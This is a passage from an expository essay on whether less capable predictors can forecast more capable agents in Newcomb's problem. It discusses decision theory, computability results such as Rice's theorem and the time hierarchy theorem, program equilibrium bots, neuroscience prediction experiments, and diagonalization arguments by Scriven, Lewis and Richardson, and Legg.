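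Knowing the agent's decision theory is much more useful. If the agent follows CDT, the predictor can forecast two-boxing from that alone. If it follows EDT, the predictor also needs to know roughly how confident the agent is in the forecast. A predictor with this knowledge can foresee the choice of an agent far more intelligent than itself, as long as the agent doesn't change its decision theory before choosing. Arbital calls an agent reflectively stable if it wants to think the way it currently thinks. A predictor that relies on the agent's design should find out whether the agent is stable, because a very intelligent agent that is dissatisfied with its decision theory may well come up with another.

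## Predicting one decision rather than all behaviour

Anyone who had read David Lewis on Newcomb's problem could have predicted that he would take both boxes, even if they couldn't have written his papers or guessed what he would write next. The predictor only needs to know whether the agent will take one box or two, and sometimes a single fact about the agent is enough to predict that.

Very different agents can also make the same choice. One agent takes only the opaque box because of an EDT calculation, another because it asked what its decision procedure should output, and a third because it doesn't much care about $1,000. Suppose an agent's deliberation can branch two ways at each of thirty points. There are then more than a billion possible lines of thought, but they all end in one of two choices. If nearly all of them end in one-boxing, a predictor can forecast one-boxing without knowing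 which line the agent will follow.

The predictor can therefore look for a disposition, a stable tendency to choose one way in this kind of situation. Suppose half the agents in a group tend to one-box, half tend to two-box, and each goes against its tendency 5% of the time for unforeseeable reasons. A predictor who knows only an agent's tendency will predict correctly 95% of the time for both kinds of agent.

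### A vast program with a simple rule

A program with ten billion lines of code might design aircraft, prove new theorems, and begin every decision with a short main routine. If the program faces Newcomb's problem with a predictor whose accuracy is above the EDT threshold, this routine makes it take only the opaque box. Otherwise, the routine passes the decision to the rest of the code.

Someone who reads this rule can predict the program's choice without understanding how it designs aircraft. They have to check that the program will recognize Newcomb's problem and that no other part of the code can change the rule or override its output. These checks could take a lot of work, but far less than following everything the program does. A reader who can't complete them may still be able to predict the choice with an accuracy well above 0.5005.

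The program could follow a different rule. When it faces the boxes, it scrambles a certain number with a cryptographic hash function, a standard procedure whose output looks random. It then scrambles the result in the same way, and so on a trillion times. It one-boxes if the last number is even and two-boxes if it is odd.

The reader understands this rule as well as the old one, but nobody knows how to find the last number without working through all the others. At a million steps per second, that would take more than eleven days, and a reader with less time can only guess. The change hasn't made the program more capable, and a less capable program with the same rule would be equally hard to predict.

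A long calculation doesn't always make a choice hard to predict. Suppose the rule were instead to simulate a billion rounds of Newcomb's problem with a predictor who is right 90% of the time, then make whichever choice earned more on average. The reader already knows that one-boxing earns far more at that accuracy, so they can predict one-boxing without running the simulation. The scrambled number is different because changing it at any step would have about an even chance of changing the choice.

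### The "you-complete" argument

People may be able to make their choices as hard to predict as the scrambled number. In a 2005 blog post, *Dude, it's like you read my mind*, Aaronson imagines someone standing in front of the boxes and getting annoyed with the predictor. The predictor reminds them of Andrew, a counsellor at Camp Kirkville who once told them off for hiding candy bars. They count the letters in "Camp Kirkville", "Andrew" and "candy bar" and get 27. Because 27 is odd and opening only one box would be an odd thing to do, they one-box. To foresee this, the predictor would have to know which memory would come to mind and what the person would do with it.

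*The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* repeats the argument, using the name of an obscure childhood friend as the example. Aaronson suggests that predicting your choice is "you-complete", since you could base it on anything you like. The term comes from complexity theory, where a problem is complete for a class if solving it would be enough to solve every other problem in the class. By analogy, anyone who could reliably predict how many boxes you will take could also predict everything else about you. Aaronson thinks such a predictor must have a simulation of you so detailed that it is another copy of you.

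If he is right, you can't be sure that you aren't the copy. This matters even to an agent following CDT, because the copy's choice causes the predictor to fill the box or leave it empty. Neal works out the result for someone who thinks they are equally likely to be the copy or the real person, and who wants the real person to get the money either way. Compared with two-boxing, one-boxing loses $1,000 if they are the real person and gains $1,000,000 if they are the copy, so CDT favours one-boxing by an average of $499,500. But this reasoning needs a simulation good enough to leave you in doubt about which one you are. Lewis had no reason for such doubt if the predictor had only read his papers.

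Wolfgang, a commenter on the blog post, objected that the predictor doesn't have to forecast all of your behaviour and inner feelings, and might need to predict only a small part of your brain. Aaronson replied that you could choose to base your decision on any of those feelings, so whoever can predict the decision should be able to predict the feelings too. This doesn't follow, because the predictor needs to know only what a particular person's choice will in fact depend on. Another commenter doubted that people, with their limited computing power, can make a decision depend on any aspect of their experience they choose. Aaronson then clarified that the predictor must be able to predict your choice and anything else about you or your surroundings that might affect it. That may be very little for someone with convictions as firm as Lewis's.

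Wolfgang later pointed out that if Aaronson's solution became famous, the predictor would only have to check whether a person knew and accepted it. The same method would work on Aaronson, who calls himself a one-boxer. He argues that one-boxing is better whatever the letter count, so someone who accepts his argument has no reason to count the letters.

Aaronson's claim does hold if the agent's choice can depend on any part of its mind and the predictor must be nearly perfect. This dependence needn't be intentional. Neal's examples are a memory that happens to surface during deliberation and a pencil lead that breaks during a calculation. He suspects that some people's choices are so sensitive that even a slightly inaccurate simulation of them could choose differently, which is why he thinks only a simulation of their thoughts could predict such people nearly perfectly.

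Lower accuracies leave room for a great many letter-counters. Suppose a fraction s of people decide by something the predictor can't foresee at all, so that it does no better than a coin toss with them. Suppose it is always right about everyone else, and that these others split evenly between one-boxing and two-boxing. Its accuracy is then:

R = (1 − s) + s/2 = 1 − s/2

If half of all people decide in unforeseeable ways, R is still 0.75. It falls to the EDT threshold of 0.5005 only when s reaches 99.9%. (People who know that they are letter-counters shouldn't apply the overall figure to themselves.)

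### What Rice's theorem rules out

In reply to Wolfgang, Aaronson compared his argument to the halting problem, the task of determining whether a program will ever finish. Alan Turing showed that no program can do this correctly for every program. Rice's theorem, which Yampolskiy cites, extends this result to non-trivial semantic properties, a term used in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025). A property is semantic if it concerns what a program does rather than how its code looks, and non-trivial if some programs have it and others don't. One-boxing meets both conditions.

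*The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) reproduces the standard proof, which is easy to adapt to Newcomb's problem:

1. Take any program P, and build an agent that runs P when it faces the boxes and takes only the opaque box if P finishes.
2. If P finishes, the agent one-boxes. If P runs forever, the agent never takes anything.
3. So a method that could decide whether any given agent one-boxes could also decide whether any given program finishes.
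4. No method can do that, so no method can decide whether every possible agent one-boxes.

The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, but it doesn't identify any particular agent whose choice nobody can predict. If P prints "hello" and stops, the agent in the proof is obviously a one-boxer. The ten-billion-line program with the readable rule is also predictable.

The proof also relies on agents that might never choose. If an agent is certain to take something within an hour, a predictor with its program and exact situation could predict its choice by running the program until it chose. Melo and colleagues make a similar point about AI alignment, by which they mean that a system's outputs always satisfy a given standard. They show that alignment in this sense is undecidable for arbitrary programs but decidable for programs that always halt. An ordinary neural network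 always halts, since it performs a fixed amount of computation for each input.

Decidable problems can still require far too much computation to solve. Checking a network on every possible input of L bits takes 2^L runs, which is infeasible even for 300 bits. Melo and colleagues therefore recommend building systems from parts with proven properties, combined in ways that preserve those properties. A Newcomb predictor's task is easier if it knows exactly what the agent will see, because it needs the answer for only one input.

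Researchers disagree about how far Rice's theorem applies to machines in general. Alfonseca and colleagues used it in 2021 to argue that no general method can decide whether an AI system will cause harm. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, argues that the theorem doesn't in general settle whether one can decide if an arbitrary machine has a given trait, such as being moral or contained. A Newcomb predictor doesn't need a method that works for arbitrary machines, so this dispute doesn't have to be settled for it to succeed.

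### Prediction by proof

A predictor with an agent's source code can sometimes prove what the agent will choose without running it. *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, 2014) studies programs that predict each other this way. Two programs play the game once, and each can read the other's code before choosing. The paper belongs to the study of program equilibrium, which treats choosing a program to play on one's behalf as a move in a larger game.

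Each program could try to simulate the other, but the first would then have to simulate the second simulating the first, and so on without end. Earlier researchers avoided this with a program that Barasz and colleagues call CliqueBot, which cooperates only if the other program's code is identical to its own. But two CliqueBots written with different notation would defect against each other, even though they work the same way.

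FairBot searches for a proof in Peano arithmetic, a standard set of axioms about whole numbers, that the other program will cooperate with it. If there is such a proof, FairBot cooperates, and otherwise it defects. As long as the axioms don't prove anything false, FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it.

When two FairBots play each other, each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. Despite this circularity, Löb's theorem guarantees that the proofs exist, so both cooperate, even if they are written in different programming languages. A version that looks only at proofs up to a certain length also cooperates with itself if the limit is high enough.

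FairBot only needs to prove that its opponent will cooperate with it, not predict everything the opponent would do. If the opponent's main routine is to cooperate with everyone, the proof is short, however much unused code follows that routine. FairBot will then cooperate too, although it could safely have defected. A variant called PrudentBot does better by predicting what its opponent would do in two situations rather than one. It cooperates only if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it and, using slightly stronger axioms, that the opponent would defect against a program that always defects. PrudentBot therefore cooperates with FairBot but defects against a program that cooperates with everyone.

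Barasz and colleagues describe their game as analogous to Newcomb's problem. A predictor modelled on FairBot would put the million in the opaque box only if it could prove that the agent will one-box. It would never fill the box for a two-boxer, but it would leave the box empty for any one-boxer whose choice it couldn't prove. Let x be the fraction of one-boxers for whom it finds a proof. One-boxing is then worth x × $1,000,000 on average, and two-boxing is worth exactly $1,000. If an agent following EDT knows nothing more about its own case, it one-boxes whenever x is greater than 0.001, so it would one-box even if the predictor failed to find a proof for 99% of one-boxers.

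This method can't handle some programs. Barasz and colleagues note that it is easy to write a program whose choice the axioms can't settle. They also describe a series of programs, the WaitFairBots, whose cooperation takes stronger and stronger axioms to prove. If a program defects against one that always defects, and its choices depend only on what it can prove about its opponent's behaviour, it won't reach mutual cooperation with any WaitFairBot past a certain point in the series.

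Even when a proof exists, finding it may take an impractical amount of computation. Barasz and colleagues say that their programs are often very inefficient, and that their theorems show only that this kind of cooperation is possible. For the program that scrambles a number a trillion times, the only proof anyone knows how to produce is a record of the whole calculation, so looking for a proof takes a predictor at least as much work as running the program.

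## Predictors with more time, computing power, data or earlier access

A predictor that can't find a shortcut through an agent's reasoning may still be able to carry out the same reasoning itself. The program that scrambles a number a trillion times needs more than eleven days to choose, but a predictor with a copy of it, a similar machine and two weeks' notice can forecast the choice exactly. With a machine a thousand times faster, the predictor needs less than 17 minutes. This would work even if the program were far better at mathematics than the predictor, which only has to run the copy.

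The argument from capability has an exception for predictors with extra resources. How much this exception matters depends on what each resource helps a predictor do and how often predictors less capable than the agent have it.

### Running a copy of the agent

An agent that is a computer program is easy to copy because, as Neal notes, digital computers are designed so that a program's exact state can be duplicated. If the copy runs on a faster computer in the same artificial environment as the original, it can reach the agent's choice before the agent begins to deliberate, and the prediction will be perfect. A video feed from the outside world would prevent this, because the predictor would have to foresee what the camera will show.

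If the predictor's machine is of a different type from the agent's, it needs an emulator, which replaces each of the program's instructions with a few of its own. This multiplies the work by a factor that doesn't grow as the deliberation gets longer. The overhead is modest even for Turing machines, the simple abstract computers that mathematicians use in proofs. A universal machine can simulate T steps of any other Turing machine in a number of steps proportional to T × log T. When T goes from a million to a trillion, the logarithm only doubles. Emulation adds little work because an emulator handles one instruction at a time, without analyzing its purpose.

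Suppose an agent deliberates for an hour, and a less ingenious predictor has a copy of it and hardware that runs ten times as fast. The predictor finishes in six minutes. If emulation triples the work, it finishes in 18. In general, the time it needs is:

time needed = overhead × deliberation time / speed ratio

The forecast is useful only if this is shorter than the warning time, which starts when the predictor has both the copy and everything the agent will know, and ends when it must fill the box or leave it empty. For an hour's deliberation and no overhead, the results are:

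| Predictor's speed relative to the agent | Time needed | 5 minutes' warning | 20 minutes' warning | One day's warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth | 10 hours | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Equal | 1 hour | Too late | Too late | In time |
| 10 times | 6 minutes | Too late | In time | In time |
| 100 times | 36 seconds | In time | In time | In time |

A slow predictor with a day's warning can finish a prediction that a predictor a hundred times faster can't finish in five minutes. In Newcomb's problem, the prediction must be finished before the agent starts to deliberate, so a predictor that starts running a copy of the agent at that moment is too late at any speed. If the prediction only had to arrive before the agent acts, and the agent deliberated for an hour, a predictor running the copy ten times faster would finish 54 minutes early.

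A predictor with ten times the agent's hardware isn't always ten times as fast, because some steps of a deliberation can't begin until earlier ones have finished. If the agent needs an hour on one machine, and a tenth of that work has to happen in sequence, a predictor with ten such machines still needs six minutes for that part. It can split the rest across all ten and finish it in another 5.4 minutes, so the forecast arrives after 11.4 minutes instead of six. The trillion scrambles all have to happen in sequence, so a warehouse full of ordinary machines would finish them no faster than one.

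A predictor that controls the agent's machine can avoid the deadline by pausing the agent while the copy runs. The agent wouldn't notice unless it could check an outside clock. Neal mentions a version for humans, in which the person is placed in a strong gravitational field to slow their time. He says current physics allows this but it is utterly impractical.

Some very capable agents may guard their code and acquire more computing power than anyone who might want to predict them. But a defender of the objection can't infer from an agent's capability alone that it will have these advantages. Soares and Fallenstein's programmers have their agent's code because they wrote it, and they would still have this advantage if the agent became better than they are at everything else.

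### Why no shortcut works for every agent

Running a copy of the agent takes about as many steps as the agent takes. The time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to a 1965 paper by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns, rules out a general method that reads any program and finds its choice in far fewer steps. The theorem shows that some problems that can be solved in a given time cannot be solved in substantially less. For example, some problems can be solved in n³ steps, where n is the length of the input, but not in n² steps.

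Lloyd (2013), in *A Turing test for free will*, applied the proof to decisions. He considers deciders, which are programs that answer yes or no to a question. The argument goes like this:

1. Number all the possible deciders and all the questions. Give every decider a time limit, and count silence at the limit as "no".
2. Suppose some method can work out, within the same limit, how any decider would answer any question.
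3. Build a decider that, when asked question k, uses the method to find out how decider k would answer question k, and then gives the opposite answer.
4. This decider also finishes within the limit, so it has a number of its own. Call it g.
5. Ask decider g question g. It has to give the opposite of its own answer, which is impossible, so there is no such method.

(A careful proof also has to allow for the overhead of simulation and for the extra steps needed to reverse the answer. This is why the theorem rules out only substantial savings.)

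Lloyd concludes that any general method for predicting decisions must "sometimes" take longer than the decider does. *Free agency and determinism* (2021) quotes this qualified conclusion when it restates his argument. Elsewhere in his paper, Lloyd writes that anyone who wants to know a decision beforehand must put in at least as much effort as the decider, and that this is true on average. His proof establishes neither of these stronger claims, because it is a worst-case result about a whole class of problems. A method could be slow for a few strange deciders and still be very fast for all the deciders anyone will ever meet.

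Lloyd's own lunches are a counterexample to the stronger claim. For years, he and his wife ate at Josie's restaurant in Santa Fe. He would study the menu for a long time, feeling that anything was possible, and then order the half plate of chile rellenos. His wife knew all along what he would order, even though she had put in less effort than he had.

The theorem has even less bearing on a single decision, because it concerns problems with infinitely many possible inputs, and an agent in Newcomb's problem makes one choice between two options. If one tiny program prints "one box" and another prints "two boxes", one of them gives the correct forecast almost instantly, but the predictor has to know which. The theorem also does not prove that the trillion scrambles have no shortcut. People believe there is none because cryptographers have looked for one and failed to find it.

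The theorem also concerns the number of steps a computation takes, not how long they take, so a predictor with a faster machine can take more steps than the agent and still finish first. Lloyd accepts this and imagines a computer that simulates someone's brain faster than real time and presents them with their hard-won decision before they have reached it, which he thinks would be demoralizing. He also notes that methods allowed some mistakes can keep improving, even at predicting whether a decider will ever reach a decision. Newcomb's problem still arises when the predictor makes many mistakes.

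Lloyd mainly wanted to explain why people feel free. He argues that they can't in general know their own decisions without going through the process of deciding, and that this gives them the impression of free will even if physics determines everything they do. His "Turing test" is a short questionnaire to find out whether you are likely to have this impression. It asks whether you make decisions, whether you reason in a way that a computer could simulate, whether you can at least partly model yourself and others, and whether you can predict your own decisions. If you answer yes to everything except the last question, you probably believe you have free will. But someone else may still be able to predict you. Lloyd says a decision remains open to the person making it even if a neuroscientist watching their brain has already forecast it.

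The statistician I. J. Good connected free will with computing speed as early as 1971. PhilArchive, an online archive of philosophy papers, lists his three-page note from that year, "Free will and speed of computation".

### Predicting the outline without the details

The physicist Stephen Wolfram calls a process computationally irreducible if the fastest way to find its state after a million steps is to work through all million. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld asked whether someone who doesn't need the small details could still predict such processes.

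Israeli and Goldenfeld experimented on elementary cellular automata. Each of these is a row of cells containing 0 or 1, with a fixed rule that updates every cell according to its own value and those of its two neighbours. For each of the 256 possible rules, they merged blocks of neighbouring cells into larger cells and searched for a new rule that would predict the larger cells. They accepted a new rule only if, for every possible starting row, running the original rule and then merging the cells gave the same result as merging first and then running the new rule. They succeeded with 240 of the 256.

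Rule 146, for example, produces patterns that look random. You can merge its cells in threes and set each larger cell to 1 only when all three of its cells are 1. The larger cells then follow rule 128, which always leads to a steady state. Rule 128 leaves out the fine detail, but you can use it to correctly forecast how the larger blocks of 1s shrink.

Nobody has proved that rule 146 is irreducible, which weakens this evidence that a predictor can skip steps. Rule 110, which can carry out any computation that a computer can, was the only one of the 256 rules that Israeli and Goldenfeld knew to be irreducible. Their simple forecast for it is that the pattern 01010 may appear in the starting row but never afterwards. This forecast is always correct, but they admit that it is trivial.

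They also note that running rule 110 and rule 128 side by side in the same cells would make a better example. The combined process is irreducible, but the rule 128 part is easy to predict on its own. The ten-billion-line program with a readable rule for Newcomb's problem has the same structure.

Israeli and Goldenfeld were free to look for coarse questions with easy answers, but a Newcomb predictor has to answer one particular question, which may be hard even though the answer is only "one" or "two". Whether the trillionth scrambled number is odd or even is just as coarse a question, and it has no known shortcut. A coarse model works only when differences in the details rarely change the choice.

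### More data about the agent

Lloyd's wife had watched him order lunch for years, though she had no model of his brain. Even a little data on past choices can be enough for a good prediction. Suppose an agent has a fixed probability of one-boxing, and the predictor initially considers every value of this probability equally likely. After seeing the agent one-box once, the predictor should think it 2/3 likely to one-box next time. After seeing it one-box ten times out of ten, the predictor should raise that probability to 11/12, or about 92%. These probabilities would be too high for an agent that is still learning or has a reason to surprise the predictor.

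In Neal's version of the problem, nobody takes part more than once, so the predictor has to rely on other information about the agent. Data on how similar people chose can also support a forecast, but it raises the separate question of whether the agent should take that forecast into account.

More detail about an individual doesn't automatically produce a better forecast. Neal imagines a predictor that records everything about a person's brain, down to the strength of each connection between neurons. No earlier participant will have had the same brain, so the predictor can't look up how such people chose. He argues that even sophisticated statistics won't help much, so the predictor would need to understand how brains work. A predictor doesn't have this difficulty with a computer program, because the code is both a complete description of the agent and a working model of it.

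### Reading the decision from the brain

A predictor with earlier access may be able to detect signs of a decision before the agent acts, without having to reproduce the agent's reasoning. The best-known sign is the readiness potential, a slow change in the brain's electrical activity that can start more than a second before a spontaneous movement.

*The point of no return in vetoing self-initiated movements* (Schultze-Kraft, Birman and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people could win a "duel" against a computer that had learned to recognize this signal. According to the review *Free Will and Neuroscience*, players waited about two seconds after a green light and could then press a floor button with one foot whenever they liked. They earned points if they pressed it before a red stop light came on. At first, the red light came on at random times. The experimenters then trained a classifier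 on the players' brain recordings from this phase, and the computer turned on the red light when the classifier detected that a player was about to move.

Players could still cancel a movement after the readiness potential had begun if the red light came on more than about 200 milliseconds before the movement started, but not if it came on later. *The Berlin Brain-Computer Interface*, which also reports the experiment, warns that this point of no return probably varies between attempts, and that it may be impossible to tell on a single attempt whether a person has passed it.

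So a predictor that relies on this signal has to choose between an early forecast, which the person can still prove wrong, and a later one that gives almost no warning. But the players cancelled their movements because they saw a red light, and a Newcomb predictor doesn't show the agent its forecast. Without the light, many of the cancelled movements would presumably have gone ahead. The classifier's task was also simpler, since it forecast whether and when a player would press one button, not which of two options they would choose.

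People don't seem able to suppress their readiness potential on purpose. In *Suppress Me if You Can*, Schultze-Kraft, Jonany and colleagues (2021) asked participants to press a pedal 300 times and, after each press, showed them a score for how large their readiness potential had been. The participants tried to find a mental strategy that would lower the score. The researchers analysed data from 19 of them and found no evidence that anyone could do this while still moving voluntarily, though with so few people they could have missed a small effect. More importantly for Newcomb's problem, the paper cites earlier work in which the signal was almost absent when people moved because of a deliberate decision about value. Choosing whether to leave $1,000 behind in the hope of $1,000,000 is that kind of decision, so the predictor might find hardly any signal to read.

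Published success rates for this sort of prediction may also overstate how well a real predictor would do. *Predict or classify* criticizes experiments that start from each button press and look back at the brain activity before it. This method leaves out every occasion when a person felt an urge to press but didn't. A real predictor has to start from the brain activity, without knowing whether a press will follow.

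In 2013, the philosopher Peter Slezak suggested building a Newcomb predictor based on brain signals that reveal a decision 350 to 400 milliseconds before the person is aware of it. Neal calls a gap of less than half a second "ridiculous" because it leaves the agent no time to deliberate after the prediction. If someone deliberates for an hour and the detector picks up the decision half a second before the end, more than 99.98% of the deliberation has already happened, and the detector is finding out what the person decided, which is much easier than predicting it. Earlier access would help far more if it revealed a lasting disposition, which a predictor could observe days before the agent sees the boxes.

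### Simulating a person's thoughts

Neal thinks that ordinary biographical facts and crude brain measurements could put a predictor well above the EDT threshold. His near-perfect predictor would have to simulate people's thoughts. It would take extremely precise measurements of a participant's brain and body in an examination room, simulate their future deliberation faster than real time, and fill the opaque box or leave it empty before they entered the room with the boxes. It would also have to simulate that room and seal the real one off from the outside world, because anything the participant saw or heard there could affect their choice.

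A predictor that simulates a person's brain doesn't have to be as clever as the person, since the simulated person does the thinking. But it would need measuring instruments and computing power far beyond any that exist, and enough knowledge of brains to turn measurements into a simulation.

Physics may limit how accurate the simulation can be. According to the no-cloning theorem of quantum mechanics, nobody can make a perfect copy of an unknown quantum state without disturbing the original. If thoughts depended on such fine detail, the predictor couldn't copy them exactly. Neal guesses that they mostly don't, and that a close simulation is possible in principle, though it wouldn't match every person's choice.

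A close simulation would have thoughts just like the participant's. Neal assumes that it would also be conscious, because he holds the functionalist view that a mind depends on what a brain does and not on what it is made of. Participants then can't tell whether they are the real person or the simulation. This is the situation in which CDT favours one-boxing by $499,500, given even odds of being either one and a wish for the real person to get the money. Even odds aren't necessary. If q is your probability of being the simulation, CDT recommends one-boxing when:

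q × $1,000,000 > (1 − q) × $1,000

This is true whenever q is greater than about one in a thousand.

Under CDT, the advantage of one-boxing doesn't depend on the predictor's accuracy, because CDT counts only what your own choice causes. Under EDT, with even odds, the advantage is $999,000 × R. When R is close to 1, this is about twice the advantage under CDT, because your one-boxing is also evidence that your counterpart one-boxes. The two theories disagree again if you, as the simulation, wouldn't care about the real person's money. CDT then recommends taking both boxes, as usual. Neal finds that indifference bizarre in someone who can never be sure whether they are the simulation or the real person.

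He uses this result to defend CDT. If only simulation can make a predictor nearly perfect, then CDT recommends one-boxing whenever the predictor is nearly perfect. One-boxing is most tempting in those cases, which many people take as a point in favour of EDT.

The argument is weakest in its claim that accurate prediction requires simulation. Suppose everyone who faced the boxes had published a firm opinion on Newcomb's problem, with half in favour of one-boxing and half against. A predictor who read their papers might be right almost every time. Like Lewis, these people would have no reason to think they were simulations, so they should still take both boxes according to CDT. Neal could reply that they already know their own opinions and can infer the prediction from them, so their final choice gives them little further evidence about the opaque box. In that case, they would no longer have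 much reason to one-box under EDT either.

Neal doesn't assume that the right choice for a person is also right for an AI system. He is unsure, for instance, whether an AI and an exact duplicate, running on two computers in identical artificial environments, would be two conscious beings or one. An AI could still use the CDT argument despite this uncertainty. If it thinks there is more than about a one in a thousand chance that it is the copy whose output determines what goes in the opaque box, and it wants the original to get the money, then under CDT it should take only that box.

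## Agents that find out the prediction and do the opposite

If a predictor can run a copy of the agent, the agent may also be able to run a copy of the predictor. It can then find out the forecast and do the opposite. Lloyd's proof used an imaginary decider of this kind to show that no fast method works for every decider. An agent designed to defy one particular predictor in Newcomb's problem would work like this:

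1. The predictor is a program that reads a description of an agent and its situation, and outputs "one box" or "two boxes".
2. The agent contains a copy of that program and a full description of itself.
3. When the agent faces the boxes, it runs the copy on this description.
4. If the output is "one box", the agent takes both boxes. If the output is "two boxes", it takes only the opaque box.

The predictor is wrong about this agent whichever forecast it makes. If the predictor's program never produces an output, there is no forecast and the agent never chooses. The description in step 2 has to include itself. Programmers can do this with the same technique that lets a program print its own complete code.

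Finding out a prediction and doing the opposite is called diagonalization, after Georg Cantor's proof that no list can contain every real number. For any list of real numbers, Cantor described a number that differs from the first in its first digit, from the second in its second digit, and so on, so it can't be on the list.

Turing's proof that no program can solve the halting problem has the same structure. For any supposed halting checker, we can write a program that runs the checker on the program's own code. The program then runs forever if the output is "stops" and stops if the output is "runs forever", so the checker is wrong about this program.

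The consequences are milder for agents that are certain to make a choice. With enough time, a different predictor can run the defiant agent, including the step where it reverses the original predictor's output, and forecast its choice correctly. The original predictor's owner could also add a line to the program that gives the right answer for this one agent. That agent would then be predictable, although someone could design a new one to defy the amended program.

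To defy a predictor, an agent has to know the forecast, or know the predictor's method and data well enough to work it out. It must do this before it has to choose, and it must care more about defying the predictor than about anything else it could gain from the choice. An agent that knows the method but is wrong about the data may do the opposite of a forecast the predictor didn't make. Suppose the agent thinks the predictor hasn't read its diary, concludes that the forecast must be one-boxing, and so plans to two-box. A predictor that has read the diary and knows about this plan will forecast two-boxing and be right.

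### Scriven's argument

The philosopher Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, thought that such agents show a limit to what psychology could ever predict. He started from cases in which people find out a forecast without anyone announcing it. An insurance agent who refuses to cover a bad driver reveals a belief that the driver will have another accident, and the driver may take more care as a result. Psychologists could accept this easily, since they can usually keep their forecasts to themselves. Scriven argued that secrecy is no help if the subject can work out the forecast. He assumed three things:

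- The agent chooses rationally between at least two options.
- The agent is "contrapredictive", which means that any choice the predictor failed to foresee is worth more to it than any choice the predictor foresaw.
- The agent knows what information the predictor has, and can work out what follows from it before choosing.

Suppose the predictor's information correctly implies that the agent will choose option A. A rational predictor will then forecast A. The agent has the same information, so it knows the forecast and chooses something else, which means the information didn't correctly imply A. The same argument works for every other option, so true information can't imply any forecast. Scriven distinguished this from keeping a prediction secret, because here the predictor can't make one at all.

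He compared the result to Gödel's theorem. Learning more about the agent may make some of its choices predictable, but once the agent has learned the same things, it will have new choices that nobody can predict from that knowledge. Psychologists would therefore never know enough to predict everything that other psychologists do. He didn't think this refuted determinism, because someone could still explain the agent's choice exactly afterward.

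Scriven also tried to prove that he could do the opposite of any forecast. A predictor guesses at random whether he will turn his head left or right and announces the guess, and he turns the other way. An all-knowing predictor might have guessed differently, but over ten rounds, the chance that the random guesses never match the all-knowing predictor's is 1 in 1,024. He admitted that this is "a fairly trivial feat".

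Reversing the forecast, which many people think of first, doesn't help the predictor, because the agent reproduces whatever forecast the predictor finally settles on, however many reversals came before it. But an onlooker who knows both the forecast and the agent's rule can foresee the choice, as long as the agent doesn't know what the onlooker knows or doesn't care about defying the onlooker too. Scriven conceded that an agent with n options can be sure of defying at most n − 1 predictors. Newcomb's problem has two options, so if two predictors make different forecasts, one of them will be right.

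### Lewis and Richardson's reply

In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Shelby Richardson argued that Scriven had relied on a hidden assumption about how much calculation the predictor and the agent can each do.

Scriven's agent needs enough computing power to reproduce the forecast. The predictor also needs enough to finish making the forecast, because otherwise its failure shows only that this predictor was too slow. But how much the predictor must calculate depends on how much the agent calculates, and vice versa.

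Suppose the predictor forecasts by running the agent, the agent tries to run the predictor, and simulation adds no extra work. The agent has time for a million steps, and takes only the opaque box if it runs out. A predictor with two million steps can run the agent until its time runs out and correctly forecast that it will take only the opaque box. A predictor with half a million steps has to stop early and make a default guess. The agent then has time to reproduce all of the predictor's work, including the default guess, and do the opposite of what was predicted. Each side needs more steps than the other to succeed, so they can't both succeed.

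Lewis and Richardson use the name "Compatibility Premise" for the assumption that the predictor and the agent can both finish their calculations. They see no reason to accept it, and they think the strange conclusion Scriven drew from it is a good reason to reject it. They suggest that it is easy to accept by accident, because "both can do enough calculation" has two meanings. It can mean that for any agent there could be a predictor that does enough, and for any predictor there could be an agent that does enough. It can also mean that a predictor and an agent could each do enough against the other, which is what the premise requires, but this doesn't follow from the first meaning. Similarly, for every number there is a larger one, but no two numbers are each larger than the other.

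Scriven could reply that the agent might have no limit on how much it can calculate, and could put off its choice until it had finished calculating. Lewis and Richardson answer that the predictor could then be unlimited too, and both would calculate forever. They grant that an agent's limit could be as high as you like, but not that anyone could carry out an endless calculation, even in principle.

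Lewis and Richardson's reply answers Scriven, but many actual predictors could still be defeated by an agent that works out the prediction and does the opposite. The predictor in Newcomb's problem, for example, has to finish before the agent starts to deliberate. If the agent has the predictor's program and data, and a long time to think, it may well be able to reproduce the forecast. Lewis and Richardson accept that every possible predictor could meet some agent that defeats it in this way, and deny only that a single agent could defeat every possible predictor.

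### Legg's theorem

Legg (2006), in *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?*, proved a similar result about predictors that learn. His predictors are programs that read the beginning of an endless sequence of 0s and 1s and guess the next digit. The sequence could record the choices of an agent that faces Newcomb's boxes every day, with 0 for one-boxing and 1 for two-boxing. The predictor has unlimited time, memory and data, and it succeeds if it eventually stops making mistakes.

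For any such predictor, there is a sequence that it gets wrong at every step. A program can generate this sequence by repeatedly showing the predictor the digits so far and writing the opposite of its next guess. If the predictor guesses at random, the program can instead estimate the predictor's probabilities and always write the digit that the predictor is less likely to guess. The predictor will then be right no more than about half the time.

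Legg measures the complexity of a sequence by the length of the shortest program that produces it, and the complexity of a predictor in a similar way. The defiant sequence is hardly more complex than the predictor, because the program that produces it needs only the predictor's code and a few extra instructions. This gives his main theorem, in which n is any level of complexity:

1. Suppose a predictor succeeds with every sequence of complexity up to n.
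2. It fails on its own defiant sequence, so that sequence must have a complexity above n.
3. The defiant sequence is more complex than the predictor by at most a fixed amount.
4. So the predictor's complexity must be at least n, minus that fixed amount.

This resembles the argument that predicting an agent takes as much ability as the agent has, but the theorem concerns predictors that work for *every* sequence up to some complexity, so it doesn't show that any particular agent can avoid being predicted. If a program produces an agent's choices, a predictor that runs the same program is right every time and is hardly more complex than the agent.

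The predictor can also be much simpler than the agent. Suppose an agent's choices follow no pattern for the first million days, and it one-boxes every day after that. Its sequence of choices is very complex, but a predictor that always guesses "one box" makes no mistakes after the millionth day.

Legg describes one short program that eventually learns to predict any sequence whose first n digits, once n is large enough, take fewer than 2ⁿ steps to compute. After seeing n digits, it runs every program of up to n bits for 2ⁿ⁺¹ steps, and predicts the next digit using one that fits the digits so far. This would take more than 10⁶⁰ steps after only 100 digits, which is far too slow to be practical. But it shows that a predictor can be simple in Legg's sense and still forecast complicated agents if it has enough computing power.

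### Forecasts that allow for the reaction

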